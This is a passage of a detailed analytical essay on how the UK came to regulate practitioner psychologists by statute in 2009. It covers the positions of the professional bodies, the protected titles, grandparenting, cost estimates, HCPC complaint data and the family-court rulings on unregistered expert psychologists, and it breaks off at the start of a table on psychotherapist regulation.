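The unnamed trade union was the Association of Educational Psychologists (AEP), which HCPC's *Practitioner psychologists* describes as both a trade union and a professional association. In its consultation paper, the government noted that the AEP kept a list of educational psychologists with the same approved qualifications as those chartered by the BPS, and that it had a code of practice and procedures for discipline and appeals.

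The AEP's interest was to get its members onto the new register without another assessment. About 1,300 of them were not on the BPS's register, and the consultation paper left open whether these members would transfer automatically or go through a lighter form of grandparenting. At the government's estimate of £400 a head, full grandparenting would have cost them about £520,000 in total. Automatic transfer would also have meant that the state recognised the AEP's list as equivalent to the BPS's for this purpose.

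Other respondents disliked the BPS's position as gatekeeper. Some who agreed that psychologists outside the seven fields should have to meet the HPC's standards said the BPS should not be the sole judge of who was a psychologist unless it made its system more transparent. They saw an outside regulator as a way to reduce the power of the BPS, the profession's largest body.

The government reported the AEP's views on transfer and discussed one possible protected title with it, but did not report whether the AEP wanted the HPC as regulator. The 48 identical responses from Scotland do not establish the AEP's position, because the government recorded them as coming from individuals. Before the consultation, some educational psychologists had shared the doubts about the HPC. The Department said they had raised these doubts more because they wanted to know how regulation would work in practice than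 because they objected in principle.

### Business psychologists and the Department for Work and Pensions

The Association of Business Psychologists (now the Association for Business Psychology) wanted its members exempt from statutory regulation, and later recounted its campaign in *The ABP's Response to the HCPC Proposal* (2025). It argued that business psychologists seldom worked with children or vulnerable adults, and that when they met such cases they referred them to someone qualified. It considered its members closer to management consultants and human resources staff, whom nobody proposed to regulate. It said that putting them under a health regulator would impose costs that their competitors did not face and give the public no extra protection.

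Entry requirements were a further concern. The BPS required a first degree in psychology, but some business psychologists had first studied the subject as postgraduates. They risked being excluded from a statutory register or having to retrain, so the association had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its argument about risk does not depend on that interest, because a consultant who advises a company on its management structure is less likely to harm a vulnerable person than a clinical psychologist is.

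The BPS and the business psychologists cooperated because both thought the HPC unsuitable for psychologists outside health care. But the BPS wanted comprehensive statutory regulation in its place, while the business psychologists wanted voluntary standards.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disagreed with the two associations about risk. It said that occupational psychologists also helped to rehabilitate people with health problems or long-term unemployment, who were vulnerable enough to need properly trained and regulated professionals. The DWP was responsible for employment support, so it stood to gain some assurance about the people doing this work. The Department of Health called the DWP's case "compelling". The two associations and the two departments were to some extent describing different jobs, because the same title covered both advisers to boards of directors and people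 who helped the long-term unemployed.

This argument mattered because the consultation paper had suggested that there might be a case for leaving out psychologists who worked mainly with organisations. The government decided to keep occupational psychologists in. It accepted that a few business psychologists might not meet the standards, and said they could either take further training or stop claiming to practise as occupational psychologists. Those who stopped could still call themselves "business psychologists".

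In its 2025 account, the association says that its campaign helped to defeat a proposal to protect the title "business psychologist", but the consultation paper does not support that. The list of proposed protected titles published with the draft Order included "occupational psychologist" but not "business psychologist", and the draft Order's opening definitions named seven branches of psychology, none of them business psychology. The association also attributes the proposal to the HPC, although the Department of Health made it.

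The association had reason to worry, because the government's definition of a practitioner covered people who offered psychological services to organisations, and the consultation paper treated business psychologists as part of the occupational field. The campaign may have helped to win the explicit assurance that business psychologists could keep their title. But it did not get occupational psychologists removed from the Order, and anyone was free to work under an unprotected title.

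### Sport scientists and counsellors

The British Association of Sport and Exercise Sciences represented sport psychologists, physiologists and specialists in biomechanics. It was content with the HPC but objected to the grouping. It wanted a separate Order to bring all three kinds of sport scientist under the HPC together, because it thought their shared work in sport mattered more than the differences between their original disciplines. The BPS took almost the opposite position, as it put the unity of psychology first and had doubts about the HPC.

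Under the government's plan, the association's psychologists would have a statutory regulator but their colleagues would not. The plan also risked giving the association's standards less weight than the BPS's. Some respondents argued that psychologists who had already met either body's standards should not have to spend more time and money proving their competence again. The government replied that having met those standards did not necessarily show competence in one of the seven fields.

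The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) had backed the plan for a separate psychology council. In 2008, the government reported a much narrower position from BACP, which thought it tautological to list competences separately from education, training and conduct. The government replied that these overlapped. This was reasonable, since a person can complete a course and still be incompetent, or be competent and behave badly.

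BACP had more at stake than this exchange suggests, because the White Paper had already assigned counsellors and psychotherapists to the HPC. Placing psychologists there too made it even less likely that counsellors would ever have a different regulator. Waiting for a later Order gave BACP time to influence the standards for its members, but meanwhile left them without the legal status that psychologists were about to receive.

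### What the HPC wanted

The Health Professions Council (HPC) had supported taking on psychologists since the first consultation. Its *Applied Psychology consultation HPC draft response for May Council* (2005) endorsed statutory regulation and the transfer of psychologists from the register of the British Psychological Society (BPS). In 2008 the council agreed to respond that all seven fields should be regulated, while noting the issues the BPS had raised. It also objected to a proposed exemption that would have let some academics use protected titles without registering.

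Its other reservation concerned training. The government had asked whether practitioners should need three years of undergraduate and three years of postgraduate education, or the equivalent. The HPC replied that it would approve the courses that led, or had previously led, to chartered status with a practising certificate and membership of a BPS division. This would preserve the existing routes into the profession in the short term and leave the HPC free to decide later what those routes should be.

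A larger register would bring the HPC more income. At £72 each, the 12,800 psychologists on the two existing lists would pay about £920,000 a year. In a financial forecast that November, the Health Professions Council (2008) assumed a more cautious 10,068 psychologists, with a further 30,000 counsellors and psychotherapists joining later. The fees were not profit, because they would have to cover registration and the investigation of complaints. Still, the HPC had as much reason to favour its own expansion as the BPS had to resist losing its functions.

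### What changed in the final Order

The professional bodies mainly won changes to the terms on which existing practitioners would join the register. The government agreed to transfer full members of the AEP automatically. It also accepted the BPS's argument that former members of the relevant divisions should transfer if they held practising certificates, because they had already shown that they were entitled to the specialist titles. It dropped the exemption for academics, as the HPC had asked. It also added two general titles to the seven specialist ones, but not the single title that the BPS wanted.

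The HPC also kept control of training. A clear majority supported requiring three years of undergraduate and three years of postgraduate education, however the Scottish responses are counted. The government agreed that practitioners needed an undergraduate grounding in psychology, but put no minimum period of training in the law. It left the requirements to the HPC and recommended that it work with the professional bodies on them. The BPS had feared that the HPC would lower standards, and a recommendation was much weaker protection against that than a statutory minimum.

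Despite the objections, the government kept its choice of regulator and all seven fields. It refused to wait until it could also regulate other therapists, because waiting would delay the protection it expected from regulating psychologists. Some respondents complained that the regulators' new duties to cooperate did not extend to professional bodies or patients' representatives. The government promised to consider this further but kept the original wording for the time being.

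Divisions among the objectors made it easier for the government to hold its position. The BPS wanted a broader law, the business psychologists wanted no statutory regulator, and the sport scientists wanted to be under the same regulator but to stay grouped with physiologists. No single amendment would have satisfied all three. A separate psychology council, for example, would have satisfied only the BPS.

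Officials had expected to put the legislation before Parliament in April or May 2008, but it reached the UK and Scottish Parliaments on 5 March 2009, according to the Health Professions Council's *Practitioner psychologists process for removal of duplicate registrations* (2009). The Order still required the HPC to make arrangements with both the BPS and the AEP, so the BPS had to settle the practical details alongside the AEP, a trade union.

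## Whom did the 2009 law cover, and whom did it leave out?

The 2009 Order covered psychologists who wanted to use any of nine titles. Everyone else, including fully trained psychologists who chose not to register, could go on offering the same services under another name. The government had started with a description of what practising psychologists do, which looked broader than a list of titles, but left it out of the final law.

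### From a description of the work to a list of titles

In December 2007 the Department of Health proposed to regulate psychologists who met two conditions. They had to use psychological expertise to advise, counsel, assess or intervene with individuals, groups or organisations in order to improve or maintain someone's psychological health, well-being or functioning. They also needed expertise in at least one of seven fields. People who mainly taught such work to postgraduates, or managed those who did it, could count as well.

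The description of the work was so broad that a counsellor or a management consultant could claim to meet it by using psychological expertise to improve how people function. The list of fields was mainly what kept them out. The Department noted that "diagnosing and treating" would have suited most of the fields and excluded academics more clearly. It chose "assessing" and "intervening with" chiefly to accommodate occupational psychologists, whose work was the furthest from treating individual clients. The Department could have tightened the definition by leaving them out, but the government decided to keep them in.

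The Department's consultation paper said that people who were not on the register could still do this work and would lose only the right to use the protected titles. The definition identified who ought to register. It also set the limits of a proposed exemption for academics, who could have used the specialist titles as long as they did none of the work described.

The final Order did not define a scope of practice, meaning the activities that belong to a profession. The Department of Health's only explanation was that the law defined none for any other profession under the Health Professions Council (HPC). This does not show that a definition would have failed. But a good definition would have been hard to write, because any wording broad enough to cover a psychologist who advises a company on its structure would also have covered many people whom nobody wanted to regulate. The government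 also no longer needed a definition to exempt academics, because it had dropped that exemption.

Because the law set no scope of practice, the HPC had no reason to turn away people who were not practising. Any psychologist with the right qualifications could register and use the titles, provided they were fit to practise, paid the fee and kept their training up to date. For the same reason, the government could not require everyone doing the work to register. It said it expected people who mainly taught postgraduate trainees to register, because their students worked with the public, but a lecturer who did not want a protected title could ignore this.

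### The nine titles

Seven of the titles name a field: clinical, counselling, educational, forensic, health, occupational, and sport and exercise psychologist. Registrants in any of these fields can use the other two, "practitioner psychologist" and "registered psychologist". The Department had used "practitioner psychologist" in the consultation paper only for convenience, and had said that the law would not protect it. The British Psychological Society (BPS) would have preferred to protect the single word "psychologist", and "registered psychologist" was its second choice.

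The Department of Health thought that any standard for a protected title of "psychologist" would be either too low or too high. A standard that researchers and lecturers could meet would have to leave out the skills needed to treat clients, so the public would learn little from the title. If the standard included those skills, academics who had always called themselves psychologists would commit an offence by continuing to do so. The Department also objected that a single title could cover only the skills that all seven fields shared, so practitioners might no longer have to meet the special requirements of their own field.

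The government could have addressed the problem with academics by reserving "psychologist" for registrants and exempting people who only taught or did research. The Department had proposed much the same exemption for the specialist titles, but of the 45 responses on that proposal, 31 opposed it and seven supported it. The government accepted that the exemption could mislead the public about who was competent to practise. Exempting academics from a restriction on "psychologist" would have been open to the same objection, though the restriction would still have stopped untrained people from using the word to sell therapy.

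The BPS had warned of loopholes if the law did not cover everyone who delivered psychological therapies. The law left one by not protecting the title "psychologist". A person with no training could offer therapy as a "psychologist", as long as they did not falsely claim to be registered or to hold professional qualifications. The Health Professions Council's *Consultations on the registration cycle and grandparenting criteria for practitioner psychologists* (2009) summarises a related concern from a business psychologist, who argued that protecting subgroups instead of the generic title would put the public at risk and leave no room for new branches of psychology.

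Respondents to the government's consultation were almost evenly split on the proposed titles. Eighteen agreed with them (42%), 17 disagreed (40%) and eight were unsure. These figures count 48 identical replies from Scottish educational psychologists as one. Counting them separately raises the number who disagreed to 64 (71%) and lowers support to 20%. Among those who disagreed, the BPS wanted one title, some respondents wanted to add neuropsychologists, and others wanted to remove occupational psychologists. The result suggests that the list was unpopular, but it doesn't show which list people would have preferred.

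The final law left out "child psychologist", a title the draft had protected as an alternative to "educational psychologist" because the Department thought the two were interchangeable. After talks with the BPS and the Association of Educational Psychologists (AEP), the government decided that "child psychologist" referred to a specialism within both educational and clinical psychology, and that for the time being it would protect only the names of whole fields. It promised to reconsider if unregistered psychologists used the title to pass themselves off as equally qualified. But parents looking for help are more likely to search for a child psychologist than to know the names of the seven fields.

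### The hard cases

People whose work did not fit neatly into a field could usually keep a familiar title whether or not they registered.

| Group | How they could join the register | What they could call themselves without joining |
|---|---|---|
| Academics and researchers | By holding a practitioner qualification | "Psychologist", or "chartered psychologist" if the BPS had chartered them |
| Business psychologists | As occupational psychologists | "Business psychologist" |
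| Neuropsychologists | Usually as clinical or educational psychologists | "Neuropsychologist" |
| Coaching psychologists | Only through one of the seven fields | "Coaching psychologist" |
| 1,400 holders of BPS practising certificates who fitted no field | By showing the HPC that they met its standards | "Chartered psychologist" |

The government left **academics** out because they offered no psychological services to the public, and 70 per cent of responses supported this. One respondent objected that academics taught clinical skills and needed to keep them up to date, and another feared a two-tier profession. Once the exemption was gone, a professor who studied criminals but had never trained as a practitioner could not use the title "forensic psychologist". An academic who also saw clients was supposed to register, but the law required this only if they used a protected title.

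According to a March 2009 paper in the HCPC's archive, a respondent who worked mainly on staff selection and organisational surveys told the HPC that they would not register if the law covered occupational psychologists, and would call themselves a "business psychologist" instead. The Association of Business Psychologists also opposed regulation, but asked for its principal members to transfer automatically if it went ahead. The HPC replied that the Department decided which registers would transfer, and the Order included only those of the BPS and the AEP.

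**Neuropsychologists**, who specialise in how the brain affects thought and behaviour, were treated differently depending on their training. Most in the UK had qualified as clinical or educational psychologists before taking a specialist qualification. They could transfer as clinical or educational psychologists, and the HPC could note their specialism beside their names. Others, mostly trained overseas, had a narrower background and no automatic right to transfer. The HPC would decide how to assess them if they applied. The government said it would consider making neuropsychology a separate field if a UK course ever led directly into it.

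The criminal law did not protect the title of **coaching psychologists**, who help people to improve their performance or reach goals, partly because of how the BPS, a private society, had organised itself. The seven fields the law covered matched seven of the Society's divisions, but coaching had only a "special group". In *To be or not to be Registered?*, a 2009 editorial in a coaching psychology journal, Palmer and Cavanagh recalled that parts of the BPS had resisted making the group a division. If it had become one, they thought, its members would probably have gained chartered status as coaching psychologists and moved to the HPC's register automatically. Instead, anyone could use the title, whether or not they were a psychologist.

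The 1,400 certificate holders who did not fully meet any division's standards were the most awkward group for the BPS, because it had already licensed them to practise. Some were academics who gave advice within their own subject or appeared in court as expert witnesses. Others offered clients a full service, but in one narrow area. A further 1,600 certificate holders did not belong to a relevant division but were eligible for one, and would transfer if the BPS placed them in a division in time.

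The government wanted those offering a full service to prove their competence to the HPC, and to train further if necessary. It wanted the academic consultants to make clear that they were not qualified practitioners, and to cut back their consultancy or retrain if they had to. Sixty per cent of responses agreed that certificate holders should have to meet the HPC's standards, and 28% disagreed. The government had a fair answer to those who thought a second assessment wasteful, since the certificate did not show competence in any of the seven fields. But a certificate holder who failed the HPC's assessment could still practise as a "chartered psychologist", a title many clients would find just as impressive as "registered psychologist".

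The register also left out trainees and, in Scotland, clinical associates in applied psychology. The HPC advised that trainees could put "trainee" or "student" in front of a protected title to avoid misleading anyone. The clinical associates worked for the National Health Service (NHS), had master's-level training and delivered therapy within a defined area. The universities of Stirling and Dundee asked the HPC to let the associates join the register, but the Order did not list them as a field.

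In some lines of work, even psychologists who clearly belonged to one of the seven fields could leave the register and lose little. Palmer and Cavanagh gave the example of an occupational psychologist, who could leave and still see private clients and use the titles "psychologist", "business psychologist", "coaching psychologist" and "chartered psychologist". Banks and insurers might see no benefit in hiring someone from a health register. A clinical psychologist in the NHS had much less choice, because employers there would expect the protected title.

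### How existing psychologists joined

Most practising psychologists joined the register through the automatic transfer on 1 July 2009. They then had from August to October to sign a professional declaration and pay the HPC's fee. The HPC approved every course that had led to either of the transferring registers, so people whose membership had lapsed could still apply with their qualification. Students halfway through one of these courses could apply when they finished.

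Grandparenting was for people who had been practising without an approved qualification. They had three years to apply. After that, anyone trained in the UK would need to have completed an approved course. The BPS's division for occupational psychologists asked for six years, because some applicants had no first degree in psychology and would have to study for one while working.

Applicants with a long enough record of lawful, safe and effective practice could rely on that record, while others had to show that they met the HPC's standards of proficiency. Under the draft criteria, applicants would describe their practice and supply up to three case studies. Assessors from the applicant's own field would judge the evidence and could set a test. The HPC would also consider whether the applicant had insurance, belonged to a professional body or had faced complaints.

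The BPS accepted the principle of grandparenting but reported a view that it could undo years of work to raise standards. In its response to the Health Professions Council, it pointed out that the criteria might treat the more responsible applicants more harshly, because applicants who had joined a professional body could have complaints on file and those who had avoided joining would not. Several respondents also wanted every applicant to provide a reference from a psychologist. The draft criteria made references optional, although they would have been an easy way to check people who had worked for years without supervision by any professional body.

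The BPS expected very few clinical psychologists to need grandparenting. NHS posts had long required eligibility for chartered status, and no UK university offered a clinical course without BPS accreditation. The voluntary system already covered nearly everyone in this field who wanted an NHS job, so the new register changed their legal position more than who was practising.

### What the government expected it to cost

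The Department of Health estimated that regulating psychologists would have a net effect between a saving of £0.8 million and a cost of £4.5 million over five years. It counted 11,500 psychologists on the BPS register, 1,300 who were only on the AEP's list, 2,700 who were unregistered, and 1,400 expected grandparenting applicants.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11,500 on the BPS register | Pay £72 instead of £130 a year, saving £667,000 a year | No change |
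| 1,300 only on the AEP's list | Pay £72 instead of £159 a year, saving £113,100 a year | No change |
| 4,100 others: annual fee | £72 each, or £295,200 a year | £130 each, or £533,000 a year |
| 4,100 others: joining fee | None | £40 each, or £164,000 once |
| 4,100 others: assessment | £400 each, or £1,640,000 once | £400 each, or £1,640,000 once |
| **Total over five years** | **Saving of about £0.78 million** | **Cost of about £4.47 million** |

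In the low estimate, psychologists already on a register save a total of £780,100 a year and newcomers pay £295,200, a net saving of £484,900. Over five years the net saving is £2.42 million, from which the Department subtracted the £1.64 million for assessments. For the high estimate, the Department assumed that the HPC's work costs as much per person as the BPS's, so existing registrants save nothing and newcomers pay more. The summary sheet of the same assessment gives a slightly different range, from a saving of £0.5 million to a cost of £4.6 million.

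The low estimate is hard to believe, because psychologists would save money only by leaving the BPS or the AEP, and many had reason to stay. If all 12,800 kept their memberships and also paid the HPC £72 a year, they would spend an extra £4.6 million over five years. Newcomers' fees and assessments would bring the total to about £7.7 million, well above the Department's high estimate. The HPC actually charged slightly more in 2009, at £76 a year.

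The Department may also have overestimated the cost. It assumed that all 4,100 newcomers would pay to join, but the law let them keep working under an unprotected title. Each newcomer who did so would reduce both the cost of regulation and the number of practitioners it covered. The assessment put no monetary value on the benefits, so it could not show whether regulation was worth the money.

### The dispute over the entry qualification

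The transfer dealt with existing psychologists, but the HPC still had to decide what qualification newcomers would normally need. The BPS wanted doctoral level for every field. The HPC consulted from November 2007 to February 2008 without recommending an answer, and gave two examples only to show how a threshold worked. One was a master's degree with further training for the whole profession. The other was a separate level for each field, such as a doctorate for clinical psychologists. The HCPC's March 2009 paper summarises the 39 responses.

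The law let the HPC require only the education people needed to practise safely and effectively, which made the BPS's case difficult. Supporters of a doctorate had to show that shorter training could not produce a safe psychologist. Showing that most psychologists already trained for as long as a doctorate takes was not enough.

The BPS repeated its claim that every route already reached doctoral level, and argued that a lower standard would lead to worse decisions about vulnerable or dangerous people. Its clinical division would accept different thresholds for different fields if the alternative was a lower threshold for everyone. The University of East Anglia supported a doctorate for clinical psychologists but doubted that the other fields could all claim the same level.

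The Scottish Government's health officials saw no need to require a doctorate for safe practice, because the clinical associates had master's-level training and did the same work as clinical psychologists within a narrower area. This was some of the most concrete evidence on either side, but the associates may be safe partly because their work is narrower. Scottish education officials warned that requiring a doctorate would immediately reduce the supply of educational psychologists. The Polish Psychologists Club feared that the requirement would keep out people who had qualified elsewhere in Europe and leave the public to seek help from less qualified practitioners.

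On 20 May 2009, six weeks before the register opened, the HPC's education committee voted on the minimum qualification for psychologists. The Health Professions Council's *Public minutes of the 40th meeting of the Education and Training Committee* (2009) record that the committee rejected outright a doctorate for all fields. It voted ten to three to recommend a master's degree, provided the wording also required further training and experience. The committee wanted the HPC to explain that this did not lower standards, because the minimum for public safety was different from the level a profession might set in order to develop.

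The full council was not satisfied with the wording, so it sent the decision back to the committee and arranged a special meeting for 11 June, according to the Health Professions Council's *Matters arising* (2009). No field admitted people with a master's degree alone, so mentioning only a master's degree could have misled universities and students about what they needed.

Supporters of a doctorate used the delay to make their case again, especially for clinical psychology. A paper of 2 June in the HCPC's archive shows that they compared the HPC's own standards with the official description of a doctorate. Both, for instance, expected people to make informed judgements on complex issues without complete information. That similarity was weak support for requiring a doctorate, because the official description of a master's degree also included sound judgements made without complete data. Their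 argument about research was better, because the HPC's standards required all psychologists to be able to design and conduct research, and doctoral courses combined research training with clinical practice.

The British Psychological Society (BPS) appears to have won at least part of what it wanted. In the BPS's annual review for 2009, its division for educational and child psychologists welcomed the HPC's decision to take the Society's advice on the entry qualification. This suggests that the HPC did not apply the committee's single master's threshold, at least to educational psychologists, who by then needed a doctorate everywhere in the UK except Scotland.

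A higher threshold could not guarantee that training would stay at that level, because the HPC's thresholds are only what it "normally" expects. If a university designed a shorter course that met all the other standards, the HPC could not lawfully reject it just because it led to a lower degree.

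## Did statutory regulation protect the public better?

Statutory regulation gave the public one clear new protection by making it a crime for psychologists who have been struck off to keep using a protected title to deceive people. It is much harder to tell whether fewer people have come to harm as a result. The psychologists on the old registers in the seven fields moved to the new one on the same day in July 2009, which left no similar group for comparison.

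Complaints are the closest thing to a measure of harm, but they are a poor one because they rise both when practitioners behave worse and when complaining becomes easier. The regulator, by then called the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), launched an online complaint form in February 2025, according to its *Fitness to Practise Data ‘Concerns this year’ Supplementary Report 1* (2026). In the financial year that began that April, complaints across its 15 professions rose by 41%. The form may explain some of that increase, but complaints had also risen in each of the previous four years.

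Complaints can also rise without a regulator removing more practitioners. *GDC fitness to practise concerns rise 26%* (2026) reports that the General Dental Council received 1,766 new concerns in 2025, about a quarter more than in 2024, but removed 18 people from its register in both years.

### The complaint figures

The register had 30,383 practitioner psychologists on 31 March 2025, according to the HCPC's *Fitness To Practise Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). This is about twice as many as joined in July 2009, so the register has grown even though people can work under an unprotected title without registering. The HCPC cannot count how many people do so.

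The HCPC received 397 concerns about psychologists in 2024–25, about a sixth of its total. After it first sifted out matters beyond its remit, 349 psychologists had at least one concern against them. That is 11.5 for every 1,000 psychologists on the register, the highest rate of any profession. Paramedics came next at 11.1, and the average was 5.4.

The HCPC does not explain why psychologists have the highest complaint rate. One possibility is that many of them write reports that help decide whether someone keeps a child, leaves prison or gets a school place, and the person who loses has a reason to complain. If so, the high rate reflects the kind of work psychologists do more than how well they do it. The HCPC warns against using the number of complaints to judge whether they are valid. It also cannot tell who on its register is practising, which makes comparisons between professions less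 reliable.

In 2003 the British Psychological Society (BPS) told the regulator that it investigated between 80 and 120 complaints a year. It had 10,611 chartered psychologists, so that is 7.5 to 11.3 complaints per 1,000, not far below the HCPC's figure two decades later. The comparison is rough because the two bodies sifted complaints differently, and the BPS's true rate was lower if some of the complaints concerned members without chartered status. At most, the figures suggest that statutory regulation did not obviously bring out a large number of complaints that the BPS had been missing.

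The BPS had passed on a worry that grandparenting would undo years of work on standards. Across all professions, 9.5 in every 1,000 people who had joined this way had a concern against them in 2024–25, compared with about 5.5 in every 1,000 who had trained in the UK. But the HCPC points out that the grandparented group is small and older, and that concerns become more common with age. Only about ten of the 349 psychologists had come through grandparenting, so even if the worry was justified, the route accounts for a very small part of the complaints about psychologists today.

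Sanctions would be better evidence than complaints, because a panel has tested the facts. In 2024–25 HCPC panels finished 215 cases from all 15 professions. They struck off 59 people, suspended 47, cautioned 20, put conditions on the practice of seven and let 13 leave the register by agreement. They removed another two because their register entries were false or incorrect. The other 67 cases ended without a sanction.

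A second analysis of the same year, HCPC's *Fitness to Practise Data ‘Decisions taken this year’ Supplementary Report 2* (2026), counts 131 sanctions from 212 decisions. It also reports that about half of the concerns staff assessed were serious enough to go to an investigating panel, which found a case to answer in about half of those it decided. If those rates held for a single group of complaints from start to finish, about one in six or seven would end in a sanction. The real figure may differ because many of the tribunal's decisions concerned complaints from earlier years.

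Neither document breaks sanctions down by profession, so they cannot show how many psychologists lost their registration or whether the HCPC is stricter with psychologists than the BPS was.

### How well the HCPC handles complaints

The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators and accredits voluntary registers, checks the HCPC's work against 18 standards. The HCPC met 16 of them in the Authority's *Health and Care Professions Council Periodic review 2025/26* (2026). It failed the two on how quickly it investigates and how well it supports the people involved.

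The HCPC's delays are serious. It had 4,318 open cases in March 2026, up from 3,053 a year earlier, and 2,399 of them were more than a year old. The Authority audited 42 closed cases and found significant, avoidable delays in 42% of them. Some files had sat untouched for hundreds of working days. Complainants and practitioners went long periods without updates, and some of their emails went unanswered. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the PSA* (2026), which summarises a letter to a committee of MPs, the HCPC had missed the standard for speed for the eleventh year in a row.

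Delays weaken the protection that a regulator's legal powers provide, because a psychologist under investigation can normally keep working under a protected title until the case ends. The HCPC can ask a panel for an interim order to suspend or restrict someone in the meantime. Panels granted 203 of the 239 they considered in 2024–25. The Authority found that the HCPC generally acted promptly once it identified a risk, but that it had left a risk to the public unmanaged in two of the 42 audited cases.

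The Authority was more satisfied with the decisions themselves. In 86% of the cases it examined on this point, the HCPC had gathered enough information to make a reasonable decision, an improvement on the 2022/23 audit. The Authority thought investigating panels had wrongly closed two of 13 cases. It also reviewed 331 final decisions and took six to court. These figures cover every profession the HCPC regulates, and the audit was small, so it may have included few or no psychologists.

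Before 2009, the BPS predicted that the HCPC would lack the expertise to judge such a broad profession. Each investigating panel has a lawyer, a lay person and one member of the practitioner's own profession. In its audit, the Authority checked whether the HCPC followed a sound process. It did not check whether a clinical psychologist can fairly judge an occupational one, so the audit does not show whether the panels have enough expertise.

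A separate psychology council would probably not have been much faster. The Professional Standards Authority's *PSA publishes Annual Report and Accounts for 2025/26* (2026) describes slow cases as a major issue at seven of the ten regulators the Authority oversees, and most of the ten regulate a single profession or a few closely related ones. Delays seem to be common across the statutory regulation of health workers. HCPC (2026) blames unprecedented demand and outdated legislation, which it wants the government to reform. In one small example of outdated legislation from the Authority's review, the law requires a member of the HCPC's council to chair every appeal about registration, which limits how many appeals the HCPC can hear.

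Routine checks are light for psychologists who attract no complaints. Each time registrations are renewed, the HCPC picks 2.5% of registrants at random and asks them for evidence that they have kept up their training. Some people told pollsters in 2006 that health professionals underwent regular checks, which is still largely untrue.

The HCPC also investigates possible misuse of its protected titles. It had 120 open investigations in March 2026, down from 208 in May 2024, mainly because it had begun to settle low-risk cases more quickly. The Authority had no concerns about this. But these investigations cover only people who use a protected title.

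### Unregistered psychologists in the family courts

Family courts sometimes ask a psychologist to assess parents and children when the parents disagree about where a child should live. A bad assessment can help separate a child from a parent for years. Yet the 2009 law did not reserve this work for registered psychologists, and courts appointed some experts who were not registered.

In 2023 Sir Andrew McFarlane, the most senior family judge in England and Wales, ruled on one such case, *Re C*. A mother wanted to reopen findings that a judge had made against her in 2021. She argued that the psychologist who had assessed the family, called Ms A in the judgment, was not qualified to do so. Ms A was not registered with the HCPC. The Association of Clinical Psychologists UK, a professional body, joined the case and argued that Ms A should not have been calling herself a psychologist at all.

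McFarlane asked the association's barrister for a statute or regulation that supported this, but there was none. The association had to accept that the law does not define "psychologist" beyond the protected titles, and that whether someone can help a court as an expert is a question of fact.

McFarlane concluded that the court could not ban unregistered psychologists from giving evidence. The rules left each judge to decide whether a particular person was an expert. He called the "open-house nature" of the word "psychologist" unhelpful and potentially confusing, but said that tightening it was a matter for the profession and ultimately for Parliament.

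He also refused to rule on whether Ms A was competent. Doing so in that appeal would have meant judging her fitness to practise on lawyers' submissions alone, without hearing from her, and a finding against her could have damaged her livelihood. Had she been registered, the HCPC could have investigated and held a proper hearing. Because of the gap in the law, the mother had no regulator to complain to and Ms A had no tribunal that could have cleared her.

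The HCPC declined an invitation to take part, but it wrote to the court that it could do nothing about people who do the same work as its registrants and "simply avoid using a protected title". It had warned the Department of Health and Social Care about this in July 2022, specifically mentioning expert evidence in court.

*Re C* is good evidence of a gap in the law but weak evidence that the gap caused harm in that case. The mother lost her appeal. The trial judge had made her own findings from the parents' evidence, and the children's guardian, who represented their interests, had separately reached a view. Ms A's report agreed with both.

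The judgment also quotes official guidance listing titles that anyone may adopt, even without having studied psychology, including "expert psychologist", "consultant psychologist" and "child psychologist". The government had left "child psychologist" out of the 2009 Order, promising to reconsider if people abused the title.

The law restricted only titles, but companies that publish psychological tests may have restricted who could do part of the work. According to the clinical psychologists' association, some publishers sell their more demanding tests only to people with HCPC registration, chartered status or similar credentials. The association argued that Ms A could not have bought the tests normally used to measure a child's intelligence. McFarlane thought the point needed more investigation before courts relied on it.

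McFarlane told judges to check whether a proposed psychologist was registered and, if not, to explain briefly why they were appointing that person anyway. The association kept campaigning for a law to reserve "psychologist" for people on the HCPC's register. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains the work of the family courts, says Parliament did not consider this its job either and sent the matter back in 2024.

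The courts then changed their own rules. *Unregulated Experts in Family Court Children Proceedings* (Mosby, 2026) reports that the Family Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, consulted from March to June 2025 on requiring experts to be regulated. The committee limited the proposal to cases about children because disputes about money may need specialists such as pension experts, who have no statutory regulator to join, and the rule might have excluded good ones.

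McFarlane acted first, in his February 2026 judgment in *Re Y*. A court had found in 2019 that the mother in the case had turned her children against their father. 42BR's *How to manage cases involving Parental Alienation, and how to re-open them* (2026) reports that she had no contact with the children from the end of that year until 2025. McFarlane set aside the findings against her, according to 4PB (2026), a set of barristers' chambers whose members appeared in the case. The Transparency Project's *The end of unregulated expert witnesses in family courts* (2026) quotes his instruction that other judges should not, in future, let anyone give expert evidence as a psychologist in a children case unless that person was registered by a statutory body or chartered by the BPS.

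The new rules took effect on 20 July 2026. In cases about children, an expert must now be regulated by a UK statutory body or an approved legal regulator, or be on a voluntary register accredited by the Professional Standards Authority. A judge can still appoint someone else if only that person's expertise can resolve the issue, or if finding a regulated expert would delay the case enough to harm the child. The judge must then explain what the parties did to find a regulated expert and why the person chosen is good enough. Some technical experts, such as those who analyse DNA or handwriting, are exempt.

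Jaime Craig, who chairs the clinical psychologists' association, welcomed the change but disliked the inclusion of voluntary registers. The association believes that only HCPC-registered psychologists should assess individual children and adults for a court. The Transparency Project agrees that voluntary registers have little power to enforce standards, and adds that even HCPC registration is only a starting point. A psychologist can be registered without any experience of assessing a family for a court or explaining the results to a judge.

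The rule also does not protect people outside these cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New family court rules spark hope that the ‘days of bogus experts are over’* (2026) points out that anyone can still call themselves a psychologist. In July 2026 one important customer, the family courts, began to insist on regulated experts, whatever title they used. The National Health Service (NHS) had done much the same before 2009 by requiring chartered status for most of its psychology posts. A parent who pays privately for a "child psychologist" has no court or employer to check credentials on their behalf.

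### The therapists who stayed outside

Psychotherapists and counsellors are the closest guide to what might have happened to psychologists without a statute. They do some of the same work, and under the 2007 White Paper they were to have the same regulator, then called the Health Professions Council (HPC). Between July and October 2008, the HPC asked for early ideas on how to regulate them, then set up a working group of interested bodies. At the group's first meeting, in December, Department of Health officials argued that regulation would reduce the risk from "malpractice of a minority of practitioners". In their slides, HPC's *Regulation of Psychotherapists and Counsellors* (2008), they estimated that legislation would take 18 to 24 months.

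The group recommended separate parts of the register for psychotherapists and counsellors, with a higher entry qualification for psychotherapists. The HPC consulted on these recommendations from July to October 2009 and received 1,105 responses, 968 of them from individuals. The HPC's *The statutory regulation of psychotherapists and counsellors* (2010) gives the results.

| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
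|---|---|---|
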